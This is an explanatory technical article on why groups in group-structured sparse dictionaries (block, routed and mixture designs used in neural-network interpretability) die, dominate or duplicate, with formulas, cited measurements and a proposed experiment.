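# Dead and collapsed groups in subspace and mixture sparse dictionaries

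## What are group-structured dictionaries, and when is a group dead or collapsed?

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, train models called dictionaries to break a network's internal signals into reusable parts. In the more familiar kind of dictionary, each part is a single direction. In a group-structured dictionary, each part is a group, which can be a set of directions, a small sub-model, or a region with its own local axes. After training, some groups are not useful. A group may never activate, it may be used for much of the data in place of other groups, or it may activate often but add nothing.

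### Activations and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes an input, such as a token of text (a word or piece of a word) or a patch of an image, each layer produces a list of $d$ numbers, the activation vector $x$. In the language model GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768. A single entry of $x$ seldom has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The vector $x$ is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Some of these directions have to overlap because the space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which measuring $x$ along one feature's direction also picks up the features that overlap with it. The features can still be recovered if few are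 present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the sum. It has $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $d$, and each latent owns one direction in the decoder. The version with top-k selection works like this:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{pre}$ from the input, then scores every latent against the result. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining latent's direction by its score and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this kind on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, of which between 8 and 128 were active on a given token.

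### Why one direction is sometimes too few

Some concepts form curved shapes in a model's activations rather than lines. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled sentence templates with different values of one concept and looked at the resulting activations in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The days of the week formed a cycle. Colours lay on a bowl, with hue running around it. These shapes also mattered to the model's behaviour. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster towards "Thursday" changed the output probabilities smoothly.

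One number, the angle $\theta$, specifies a point on a circle, but the circle spans two directions because its points have coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An ordinary SAE can represent the circle with a small fixed set of latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each cover a short arc. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix the two, so the circle is rarely visible in any one latent and researchers have to reassemble it afterwards. Group-structured dictionaries put related latents in the same group from the start.

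### Three designs

Below, $G$ is the number of groups, $b$ is the number of dimensions per group, and $k$ is the number of groups active on one input.

**The block dictionary** is the most direct extension of the SAE. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, give each group $g$ a code $z_g$ with $b$ signed entries and a decoder $D_g$ with $b$ directions. The encoder computes all $G$ codes, measures the length of each, and keeps the $k$ longest:

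$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ groups with the largest } \|z_g\|_2$$

Length is the right quantity to rank by because the axes inside a group are arbitrary. Rotating them, and rotating the code to match, changes the code's individual entries but not its length or the group's contribution to $\hat{x}$. With $b = 1$ the design reduces to a top-k SAE whose latents can take either sign and compete on absolute value. Fel and colleagues also describe a version that makes the directions within a group perpendicular, and another that replaces the fixed count with a learned threshold on each group's length, so that $k$ becomes an average.

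**The routed dictionary** borrows from mixture-of-experts models, networks in which each input passes through only some of the parameters. Mudide and colleagues split one large SAE into $G$ smaller expert SAEs $E_1, \dots, E_G$ and add a router:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{router}(x - b_{router})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{pre}$$

Here $i^*$ is the expert with the highest probability. Only that expert runs, which avoids scoring every latent, the step that takes the most compute in a wide SAE. The factor $p_{i^*}$ lets the reconstruction error train the router. Each group is a whole expert. Its latents become available together, and ordinary top-k then selects among them.

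**The mixture** starts from a probability model of where activations fall. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit a mixture of factor analysers, in which component $g$ is a Gaussian cloud with a centre $\mu_g$ and a few directions $W_g$ of local variation:

$$p(x) = \sum_g \pi_g\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_g,\; W_g W_g^\top + \Psi), \qquad r_g(x) = \frac{\pi_g\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_g, C_g)}{\sum_h \pi_h\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_h, C_h)}$$

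Component $g$ has covariance $C_g = W_g W_g^\top + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is noise shared by all components. The mixing weight $\pi_g$ is the prior probability of component $g$, and the responsibility $r_g(x)$ is the probability that component $g$ produced the input $x$. The reconstruction is the average of each component's centre plus its local offset, weighted by the responsibilities. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with up to about 32,000 components and ten directions in each.

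A block dictionary adds contributions from several groups, whereas a mixture assumes that one component produced the activation. The mixture's reconstruction is also written as a weighted sum, but its weights, called responsibilities, add up to one. They represent uncertainty about which single component is correct, so they cannot represent two components being present together. If an activation carries both a weekday and a language, a block dictionary can activate a group for each and add their contributions. A mixture needs a region for the combination, such as Wednesday in French, or a region for one of the two with the other fitted into that region's local directions. Fel and colleagues tested this on synthetic sums of known shapes and found that decoding a mixture's learned subspaces additively raised the variance recovered per shape from 0.38 to 0.88.

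The routed dictionary of Mudide and colleagues also selects one expert, but sums latents within it. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) moved the design towards a sum across experts. Its router activates $e \geq 2$ experts, and the model applies a single top-k selection across all their latents, then sums the experts' outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities.

| Design | One group is | Groups active per input | Firing rate under even use | Decoder vectors per group |
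|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | a subspace | $k$ | $k/G$ | $b$ |
| Routed | a small SAE | 1, or $e$ | $1/G$, or $e/G$ | $M/G$ |
| Mixture | a centre and local directions | 1 (highest responsibility) | $1/G$ | $b+1$ |

We can begin to see from the table why collapse looks different across designs. In a block dictionary, a group that fires on every input still leaves $k-1$ places for other groups, but in designs that allow only one active group, each input that activates one group is unavailable to all the others.

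### Four ways for a group to fail

The basic measurement is the firing rate $f_g$, the fraction of inputs in a window of data for which group $g$ is active. In a mixture, a group can count as active when it has the highest responsibility for the input. The mixing weight $\pi_g$ is a soft version of the firing rate, because in a maximum-likelihood fit it equals the group's average responsibility over the training data.

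A **dead group** has $f_g = 0$ over the window. Whether a group counts as dead depends heavily on the choice of window, as the arithmetic further down shows.

A **dominant group** takes far more of the inputs than the data warrant. One measure is the largest firing rate divided by the mean. It equals 1 under even use. Another is the effective number of groups, which comes from the entropy of the loads:

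$$G_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_g q_g \ln q_g\Big), \qquad q_g = \frac{f_g}{\sum_h f_h}$$

The effective number of groups equals $G$ when use is even and 1 when a single group takes all the load. Suppose one of 64 experts takes half the inputs and the other 63 share the rest equally. The largest load is 32 times the mean, and the effective number is about 16. But 48 dead experts and 16 evenly used ones also give an effective number of 16, so the number is hard to interpret without a count of dead groups. The two load measures can also differ sharply in how much imbalance they show. In a block dictionary with $G = 32{,}768$ and $k = 16$, a group that fires on every input has 2,048 times the mean load, but the effective number only falls to about 21,600 if the other groups stay even.

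Neither measure can prove that something is wrong, since some features really are more common than others. The interpretation also depends on the data. Xu and colleagues ran 1,500 past-tense verbs through their routed dictionaries and plotted the cumulative share of activations going to the most active experts. They read a steep curve as a good sign, because a few experts had specialised in such verbs, and the flat curve of the single-expert version as a failure to specialise. That reading makes sense for a narrow slice of language, but the same steep curve over a broad corpus would be a reason to suspect dominance.

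A **duplicate group** covers ground that another group already covers. For single directions the standard test is cosine similarity. Mudide and colleagues counted decoder vectors whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.9, and found none in ordinary top-k SAEs but 5 to 10 percent in routed ones. This test can fail completely on subspaces. Take two groups that span the same plane, with the axes of one turned by 45 degrees relative to the other. Every cosine between their vectors has magnitude 0.71, well under the threshold, and yet the groups are identical. A suitable measure compares the subspaces themselves. If $Q_g$ and $Q_h$ are matrices whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two groups, then

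$$o(g,h) = \frac{1}{b}\,\|Q_g Q_h^\top\|_F^2$$

is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces score $b/d$ on average, or about 0.02 for $b = 16$ and $d = 768$, so anything far above that deserves a look.

Subspace overlap can be misleading outside block dictionaries. Two mixture components can have parallel subspaces but different centres, so they describe different regions and neither is redundant. For routed dictionaries, overlap is often useless. Two experts with 768 latents each in a 768-dimensional space can both span the whole space, in which case their overlap is 1 whatever they have learned. Counting near-identical directions works better for these dictionaries.

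The last failure is a **group with idle dimensions**: it fires, but its code varies along fewer than $b$ directions. Fel and colleagues take the covariance of a group's code over the inputs that activate it, and compute the effective rank from the eigenvalues. With $\lambda_j$ as the eigenvalues and $s_j = \lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$ as their shares, dimension utilisation is

$$u_g = \frac{1}{b}\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{b} s_j \ln s_j\Big)$$

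A group with $b = 4$ that puts 97 percent of its variance on one axis and 1 percent on each of the others has an effective rank of 1.18 and a utilisation of 0.30. Utilisation cannot fall below $1/b$, so 0.30 is close to the worst possible score for $b = 4$ but a middling one for $b = 16$. If the decoder directions inside a group are not perpendicular, it is safer to compute the eigenvalues from the contributions $z_g D_g$, because two nearly parallel directions would otherwise count as two dimensions.

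Low utilisation can simply mean that $b$ was set too high. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that 16-dimensional groups rarely used more than about four dimensions. A dead group has no active codes and so no utilisation to measure. The average over living groups can therefore rise because the groups with the lowest utilisation died.

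### Rare or dead?

If a group never fires in a window, that is evidence that its firing rate is low, and the evidence is stronger when the window is longer. For example, a block dictionary with $G = 32{,}768$, $k = 16$ and training batches of 8,192 inputs, which is within the range that Fel and colleagues swept, makes $8{,}192 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ selections per batch. If these were spread evenly, each group would be selected 4 times per batch, a firing rate of 1 in 2,048.

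One batch is too short a window to tell whether a group is dead. If firings are independent, a healthy group with an expected count of 4 fires zero times in a batch with probability $e^{-4}$, about 1.8 percent. Around 600 of the 32,768 groups would look dead in any given batch by chance.

A group that never fires in 10 million inputs, about 1,220 batches, may still have a nonzero firing rate, although under even use it would fire some 4,900 times. A group with true rate $p$ has probability $(1-p)^N$ of not firing on any of $N$ independent inputs. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/N$, so at 95 percent confidence the rate is below about 3 in 10 million. That is about 1/1,600 of the rate under even use, but a group that responds to a rare name or an unusual kind of image could fire this rarely. At the limit of the bound, such a group would fire about 1,900 times in 6.4 billion tokens.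 The bound is looser for real text because tokens about one subject come in bursts, so 10 million of them contain fewer than 10 million independent chances to fire. The group's rate also changes during training as its weights change.

The window of inactivity after which a latent is called dead varies widely between papers. These examples all concern single latents. Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, uses 1 million samples. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses one training step for toy models and 32 steps for deep networks, or 32,768 inputs at its batch size of 1,024. That paper uses the label only to choose which latents receive an extra training signal, so wrongly calling a latent dead probably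 does little harm. Because the windows differ, a percentage of dead latents from one of these papers is not comparable with a percentage from another.

A group that fires rarely may still be faulty. Many of the latents that *SynthSAEBench* counted as dead did fire occasionally, but far less often than once per window. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training having settled into a poor solution, rather than to the latents having found rare features. To tell these cases apart, one has to use a longer window and then examine the inputs that trigger the group.

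### What goes missing with a group

When a group dies, a block dictionary loses $b$ directions at once, whereas an ordinary SAE loses one direction per dead latent. With $G = 32{,}768$ and $b = 4$, a death rate of 1 percent removes about 330 groups, or 1,300 directions. An ordinary SAE with the same total number of directions would lose just as many at the same death rate, but the damage would be distributed differently. If many latents each cover a short arc of the weekday circle, losing one leaves a gap that its neighbours partly fill. If one group represents the whole circle, losing it can remove the entire concept from the dictionary, unless another group covers the same plane or several others each cover part of the circle.

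The other two designs lose different amounts. The single-expert baseline used by Xu and colleagues splits 24,576 latents among 32 experts, so each dead expert removes 768 latents, about 3 percent of the dictionary. A dead mixture component removes only a centre and its local directions, 11 vectors in the models of Shafran and colleagues. Responsibilities always add up to one, so the inputs it should have described go to whichever remaining component fits them best, even if none fits well.

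## Why do groups in a block dictionary stop activating?

A block dictionary trains a group only on the inputs that select it. It follows from the formulas that a group whose codes start out short can stay unused throughout training, because the reconstruction error never produces a gradient that would lengthen them. It is less clear why many groups would start at a disadvantage. Researchers have measured the causes on single latents, and only some of their findings apply to groups.

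### One training step

Write $W_g$ and $c_g$ for the encoder weights and bias of group $g$, so that its code is $z_g = xW_g + c_g$. Let $S$ be the set of the $k$ selected groups and $r = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. For a group in $S$, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_g} = -2\,z_g^\top r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_g} = -2\,x^\top (r D_g^\top), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_g} = -2\,r D_g^\top$$

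For a group outside $S$, all three are zero. Membership in $S$ depends on the code lengths, but it changes only when two groups swap places, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the swap itself. A group that barely misses the cut-off therefore gets no training signal, just like the group in last place. If a group misses the cut-off on every input in a batch, its weights don't change, and its codes are just as short on the next batch.

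A group activates far less often if its encoder weights are even slightly too small. Take $G = 32{,}768$, $k = 16$ and $b = 4$, and suppose the entries of every code behave like independent standard normal variables. The cut-off length is then about 4.5. A group whose encoder weights are 20 percent too small exceeds it about 190 times less often than the others, or once in every 46 batches of 8,192 inputs instead of four times per batch. A group at half the normal scale exceeds it about once in $6 \times 10^{15}$ inputs. Such a group can return only if the codes of other groups get shorter and a place in the top $k$ opens up.

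The version with learned thresholds is less forgiving. Fel and colleagues call it the Group Lasso featurizer, and its code is

$$z_g = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\|u_g\|_2},\; 0\Big)\,u_g, \qquad u_g = xW_g + c_g$$

If $u_g$ is shorter than the threshold $\theta_g$, the output is exactly zero and stays zero under any small change to $W_g$, $c_g$ or $\theta_g$, so the gradients are again zero. The training loss also includes a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the code lengths, but its gradient is zero for a silent group too. When a group is just above its threshold, the penalty shortens its code and raises $\theta_g$, and this effect does not weaken as the code shrinks. Reconstruction outweighs the penalty only if $2\,r \cdot (\hat{u}_g D_g) > \lambda$, where $\hat{u}_g$ is the direction of the code. Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while the average number of active groups is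 above a target, which limits the penalty's effect but does not reactivate silent groups.

In this version, whether $u_g$ exceeds $\theta_g$ depends only on the input and the group's own parameters, so a group below its threshold on all the data stays inactive whatever the other groups do. To become active, it needs a gradient from another source, such as an auxiliary loss.

### Norm drift

Ranking groups by code length is fair only if code lengths mean the same thing in every group, and the reconstruction loss does not enforce this. Multiply a group's encoder by $\alpha$ and divide its decoder by $\alpha$:

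$$(\alpha z_g)\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}D_g\Big) = z_g D_g$$

Multiplying a group's code by $\alpha$ and dividing its decoder directions by $\alpha$ leaves its contribution to $\hat{x}$ unchanged, but it can change the group's rank because the model ranks groups by code length. Suppose that $k = 1$ and that two groups cover perpendicular subspaces. The first has a code of length 3 and decoder directions of length 1, so its contribution has length 3. The second has a code of length 4 and decoder directions of length 0.5, so its contribution has length 2. If each contribution matches the part of $x$ in its subspace, the first group would remove 9 units of squared error and the second would remove 4, but the model selects the second because its code is longer.

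Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, a group would not move far along this line of equivalent settings, because the squared size of its encoder minus that of its decoder stays constant. Fel and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately and does not preserve that difference. A group can therefore drift towards shorter codes without worsening the reconstruction, drop out of the top $k$, and then receive no gradient to bring it back. If a group drifts towards longer codes, it fires on inputs that another group would describe better.

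To prevent this, Fel and colleagues limit the overall size of each group's decoder, $\|D_g\|_F \leq 1$. This rules out a large decoder with a short code, but it still permits a small decoder with a long code because the limit is an inequality. The limit also allows the directions within a group to differ in length, and when they do, a code's length still does not equal the length of its contribution.

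The Grassmannian version, whose decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, removes the ambiguity. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder times one scale factor that all groups share, and a correction every 20 steps makes the directions perpendicular again. The code length is proportional to the length of the part of $x$ that lies in the group's subspace. A group can therefore no longer stop activating because of its scale, but it still can if its subspace points away from the activations.

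### A large mean fixes the ranking before training starts

Whether a single latent dies depends heavily on its direction. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained top-k SAEs with identical settings on language, vision, protein and genome models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 percent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the layers with many dead latents, a few activation dimensions had large values that hardly changed between tokens, so the average activation $\mu$ was far from zero.

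A latent with encoder direction $w_i$ has the score

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

before the biases have learned anything. The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input lifts the score above zero, and the ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero) silences the latent for good. If it is positive but modest, the latent passes the ReLU and still never reaches the top $k$, because the same few latents, those best aligned with $\mu$, take the places on every input.

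Simon and colleagues measure the severity by $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. For random encoder directions and roughly Gaussian activations, they derive the share of latents that are dead at initialisation:

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\Big(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\Big), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\Big(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\Big)$$

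Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. $C$ is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 inputs, and $t_k$ is 2.42 for $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents. With $\gamma = 5$ the formulas give 20 percent never positive and 94 percent never in the top $k$. With $\gamma = 15$ they give 39 and 98 percent.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and initial death was 0.82 for latents that are never positive and 0.89 for those that rank too low to be selected. Both figures depend on rescaling every token to a common size before computing $\gamma$. Without rescaling, the correlation on the vision model DINOv3-7B was $-0.61$, because the layers with the worst offsets also had the most uneven token sizes. The formula predicts somewhat too many deaths where activations have heavy tails, because occasional extreme inputs activate latents that would stay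 dead if activations were Gaussian.

Training revives some dead latents. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that had lost only on ranking revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active latents' scores fell. Latents whose scores had always been negative revived only as the shared offset moved towards the mean $\mu$, and none of them revived when Simon and colleagues froze that offset. The offset learns slowly because the active latents soon reconstruct the mean, which leaves little error for the offset to correct. At $\gamma \geq 30$, between 75 and 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

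The auxiliary top-k loss (AuxK), which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed, did not bring the share of dead latents below 75 percent in the worst real models. AuxK also applies the ReLU, so latents with negative scores get no gradient from it. In the synthetic runs, it helped at moderate $\gamma$ by keeping active latents with decreasing scores from falling below zero and dying. At $\gamma \geq 30$, most of the latents with negative scores had started out negative.

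Starting the shared offset at the centre of the activations, which amounts to subtracting the mean, worked much better. The share of latents dead at initialisation fell from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3, and from 83 percent to near zero on the protein model ESM3. After training on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead in the plain SAE, about 25 percent with AuxK and almost none in the centred SAE. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known protein concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. There is strong evidence that the mean is a cause of these deaths, since the formula predicts them, synthetic data reproduce them and subtracting the mean prevents most of them.

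The choice of centre can affect how many latents start out dead. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with enormous activations pull the arithmetic mean away from the typical token. These tokens barely affect the geometric median. At one layer of DINOv3-B, 57.6 percent of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 91.7 percent after subtracting the arithmetic mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. Fel and colleagues trained their block dictionaries on the final layer of a DINOv3 model of the same size. They rescale the activations to a standard length, but their formulas contain no offset shared by all groups.

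### Low-rank activations

Even after the mean is subtracted, activations may vary mostly along a few directions, and latents that point elsewhere then have small scores. The clearest case in the study by Simon and colleagues is the genome model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 principal components carry 99 percent of the variance. With centring alone, 73 percent of the SAE's latents were dead at initialisation. Rescaling all components to equal variance reduced that to zero, but it also changed the loss, so the SAE has to reconstruct minor directions as faithfully as major ones.

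Milder versions occur in ordinary language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that the outputs of attention layers have an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, against about 90 percent for the outputs of the other main component of each layer (the MLP) and for the residual stream, the running sum to which both add. They trained top-k SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, where $d$ is 4,096. With 32,768 latents, the percentages of dead latents were:

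| Layer and site | Effective rank | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3 | 75.7 | 57.0 |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9 | 54.7 | 25.6 |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5 | 56.7 | 39.0 |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

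At each layer the attention output has many more dead latents than the residual stream. But effective rank cannot fully explain the deaths, because the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same rank, and at $k = 32$ one has 45.7 percent dead latents and the other 0.3 percent. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open. Their SAEs also started with both biases at zero, so a large mean may account for some of these deaths. Simon and colleagues found that once they removed the mean, substantial initial death remained only where the effective rank was below about 2 percent of $d$. They compute the rank from variances, while Wang and colleagues use standard deviations, which give higher values, so the two papers' rank percentages are not directly comparable.

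Wang and colleagues propose constraining only the initial weights. They find the 768 directions along which the activations vary most, project the initial decoder onto them, and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. With 32,768 latents and $k = 50$, this reduced the average number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.334 to 0.317. With AuxK, the figures were 55 and 0.322. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made results worse, so the gain comes from the choice of directions rather than the smaller space.

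With a million latents, this initialisation was not enough, and reducing dead latents from 87 percent to below 1 percent also required SparseAdam, a variant of Adam that updates a latent's running averages only when the latent has a gradient. Ordinary Adam divides an average of recent gradients by the square root of an average of recent squared gradients. Both averages decay towards zero while a latent is inactive. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a single firing after several thousand inactive steps moves each weight by $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3, times the learning rate, and leftover momentum brings the total to about 30 times the learning rate over the following steps. A jump that large can make a newly revived latent die again. In a group, all $b$ directions would jump at once.

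### Overlapping directions

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, put the blame on the dictionary instead of the activations. Their theory concerns SAEs that keep codes sparse with an $\ell_1$ penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. For a fixed decoder, each input has an ideal sparse code. If many decoder directions nearly coincide, a tiny change in the input can switch the ideal code from one set of latents to another. For a set $A$ of active latents, this sensitivity grows roughly as

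$$H_A \sim \frac{\|D_{A^c}^\top D_A\|_2}{\lambda_{\min}(D_A^\top D_A)}$$

The columns of $D_A$ are the decoder directions of the active latents, and the columns of $D_{A^c}$ are those of the inactive latents. The numerator measures overlap between the active and inactive directions. The denominator approaches zero when active directions nearly coincide. An SAE's encoder is a single linear layer followed by a ReLU, so it cannot reproduce such abrupt switches. Training instead pushes the scores of the unstable latents below zero, where they get no gradient.

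Their alternative, AEN-SAE, adds a penalty on squared activations and lowers the $\ell_1$ penalty for latents that are often active. The squared penalty, with strength $\lambda_2$, guarantees that the ideal code moves by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the input. This bound is loose for language models, where they set $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$ and the factor is about 35.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared this design, AEN-SAE, with top-k SAEs, using no revival method for either. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 131,072 latents and about 128 active per token, 80.3 percent of the top-k latents were dead, compared with 39.3 percent for AEN-SAE. Despite having fewer dead latents, AEN-SAE had worse reconstruction, explaining 47 percent of the variance compared with 66 percent for the top-k SAE. On the small model Pythia 70M, the result depended on sparsity. The top-k SAE had more dead latents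 than AEN-SAE with about 32 active (13.9 against 1.3 percent), but fewer with about 16 active (2.3 against 6.6 percent).

The largest gap comes from their synthetic test, where each true direction mixes its own random vector with one vector common to all. With heavy mixing and 16 active latents, 97.7 percent of the top-k latents died, against 40.9 percent for AEN-SAE. This test may not isolate the effect of overlap, because if the true activations are positive, the common vector appears in every input and gives the data a large mean. With 16 activations of equal size, $\gamma$ would be about 12, and the formula of Simon and colleagues would give an initial death rate of about 96 percent for a dictionary of 1,024 latents. The match with the observed 97.7 percent could be a coincidence, because latents that lose only on ranking often revive. Repeating the test with centred data would show how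 much of the death is due to overlap.

Grouping should help when overlapping directions belong to the same group. The block dictionary selects them together, so it never has to switch between them, and the code can change smoothly as the input moves around a circle. Overlap between the subspaces of different groups would still be a problem.

### What changes for groups

The measurements above all cover single latents that can only take positive values, so the effect of a large mean on groups has to be derived. The first difference is that a group's code is signed. A block dictionary ranks groups by the length of this code, and a code that points against the mean is as long as one that points along it, so a large mean can't shut a group off by making its code permanently negative. Instead, it favours groups whose subspace contains much of the mean, and groups nearly perpendicular to it are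 rarely selected.

Suppose that group $g$ starts as a random $b$-dimensional subspace with perpendicular unit directions $Q_g$. The share of the squared mean that it captures, $\|Q_g\mu\|^2/\|\mu\|^2$, averages $b/d$ over groups. Its standard deviation relative to that average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-b)}{b(d+2)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{b}}$$

That is 1.41 for $b = 1$, 0.71 for $b = 4$ and 0.35 for $b = 16$. Larger groups start more evenly matched because a subspace with many directions is unlikely to be nearly orthogonal to the mean.

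It would be natural to conclude that fewer large groups die, but the same averaging also steadies a group's code length from one input to the next, so a group just below the cut-off gets less help from an unusual input. Measure code length in units of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The spread between groups is then about 0.6 for $b = 1$ and 0.7 for $b = 16$, while the variation across inputs is about $1/\gamma$ in both cases. Adapting the argument of Simon and colleagues to lengths gives

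$$P(\text{dead}) \approx F_b\Big(\tau_b - \frac{C}{\gamma}\Big), \qquad F_b(\tau_b) = 1 - \frac{k}{G}$$

where $F_b$ is the distribution function for the length of a $b$-dimensional standard normal vector. With one group in 128 active, the predictions at initialisation are:

| $b$ | Relative spread of captured mean | Cut-off $\tau_b$ | Dead at $\gamma = 5$ | Dead at $\gamma = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
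| 1 | 1.41 | 2.66 | 93% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 3.72 | 92% | 98% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 5.73 | 91% | 98% |

So group size should make almost no difference to how many groups a large mean leaves dead at the start. Low-rank activations lead to a similar conclusion. For random groups, the correlation between squared code lengths on two inputs is the squared cosine of the angle between them, for any $b$. If all activations lie along one line, the squared cosine is always 1 and the same $k$ groups are selected for every input.

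Groups may recover more easily than latents in ordinary SAEs, where recovery was slow because of latents with negative scores. Groups with signed codes have no negative scores. When the active groups all carry the mean, their sum overshoots it, so the reconstruction error pushes most of them to drop it. Their codes then shorten, and other groups enter the top $k$. The corresponding process took up to 200,000 steps in the synthetic runs of Simon and colleagues, so a shorter run could end before it finishes. This process does not help silent groups in the threshold version, because shorter codes in other groups do not lower a silent group's threshold.

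A test of these predictions could hold the total number of directions at 32,768 and the number of active coordinates at 256. The dictionary would have 32,768 groups with $k = 256$ for $b = 1$, 8,192 groups with $k = 64$ for $b = 4$, and 2,048 groups with $k = 16$ for $b = 16$, so one group in 128 would be active in each case. An ordinary top-k SAE with positive latents would be the control. The data would be synthetic activations with $\gamma$ set to several values between 1 and 30, plus activations from real layers with known $\gamma$, each with and without subtraction of the geometric median. Initial death rates can be measured without training, using random weights and 100,000 held-out inputs. If these rates fall steeply as $b$ grows, the formula above is wrong and the simpler argument from evenness is right.

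The training runs should use no auxiliary loss and keep decoder scales fixed, so that the effect of norm drift is not mistaken for the effect of the mean. Logging the fraction of the mean that each group captures would show whether the groups that die are the ones nearly perpendicular to it. If uncentred groups with signed codes stay dead as long as the control's negative latents do, the predicted advantage in recovery does not exist.

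## Why does one expert or mixture component absorb most of the data?

A routed dictionary or a mixture usually assigns each input to a single group, so when most groups become inactive, the few that remain active receive all the data. A router can reach this state by reinforcing its early assignments, while a mixture can reach it by settling into a solution in which one component fits all the data moderately well.

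### The router's feedback loop

Take the single-expert design of Mudide and colleagues. Let $y = x - b_{pre}$ be the centred input, $e$ the output of the selected expert $i^*$, and $p$ the router's probability for that expert. The model's output is $p\,e + b_{pre}$, the remaining error is $r = y - p\,e$, and the loss is $\|r\|^2$. With $\theta$ for the selected expert's weights and $s_j$ for the router's score for expert $j$ before the softmax, the gradients are

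$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -2p\, r \cdot \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{i^*}} = -2\,(r \cdot e)\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = 2\,(r \cdot e)\,p\,p_j \;\; (j \neq i^*)$$

The weights of all other experts have zero gradient. The router's weights get a gradient only because $p$ multiplies the output. Without this factor, the router would affect the loss only through the choice of $i^*$, which changes in jumps.

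The sign of $r \cdot e$ sets the direction of the router's update. If $e$ is the part of $y$ that the expert's active latents can reproduce, then $r \cdot e = (1-p)\|e\|^2$, which is positive, so each training step raises the selected expert's score and lowers the others'. The update is also larger for better experts. At the same $p$, an expert that reproduces 80 percent of $y$'s squared length gets an update twice as large as one that reproduces 40 percent. An expert that the router selects often therefore trains more and reconstructs better, which makes its score rise faster.

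These formulas don't compare the selected expert with the alternatives. If four experts have probabilities 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 on an input, the first gets all the training from that input, and its score rises even if another expert would have reconstructed the input better. The score stops being pushed up when $p\|e\|^2 = y \cdot e$, and an expert can also reach that point by producing longer outputs. If code lengths adapt faster than the router, the router's probabilities may stay nearly equal for a while.

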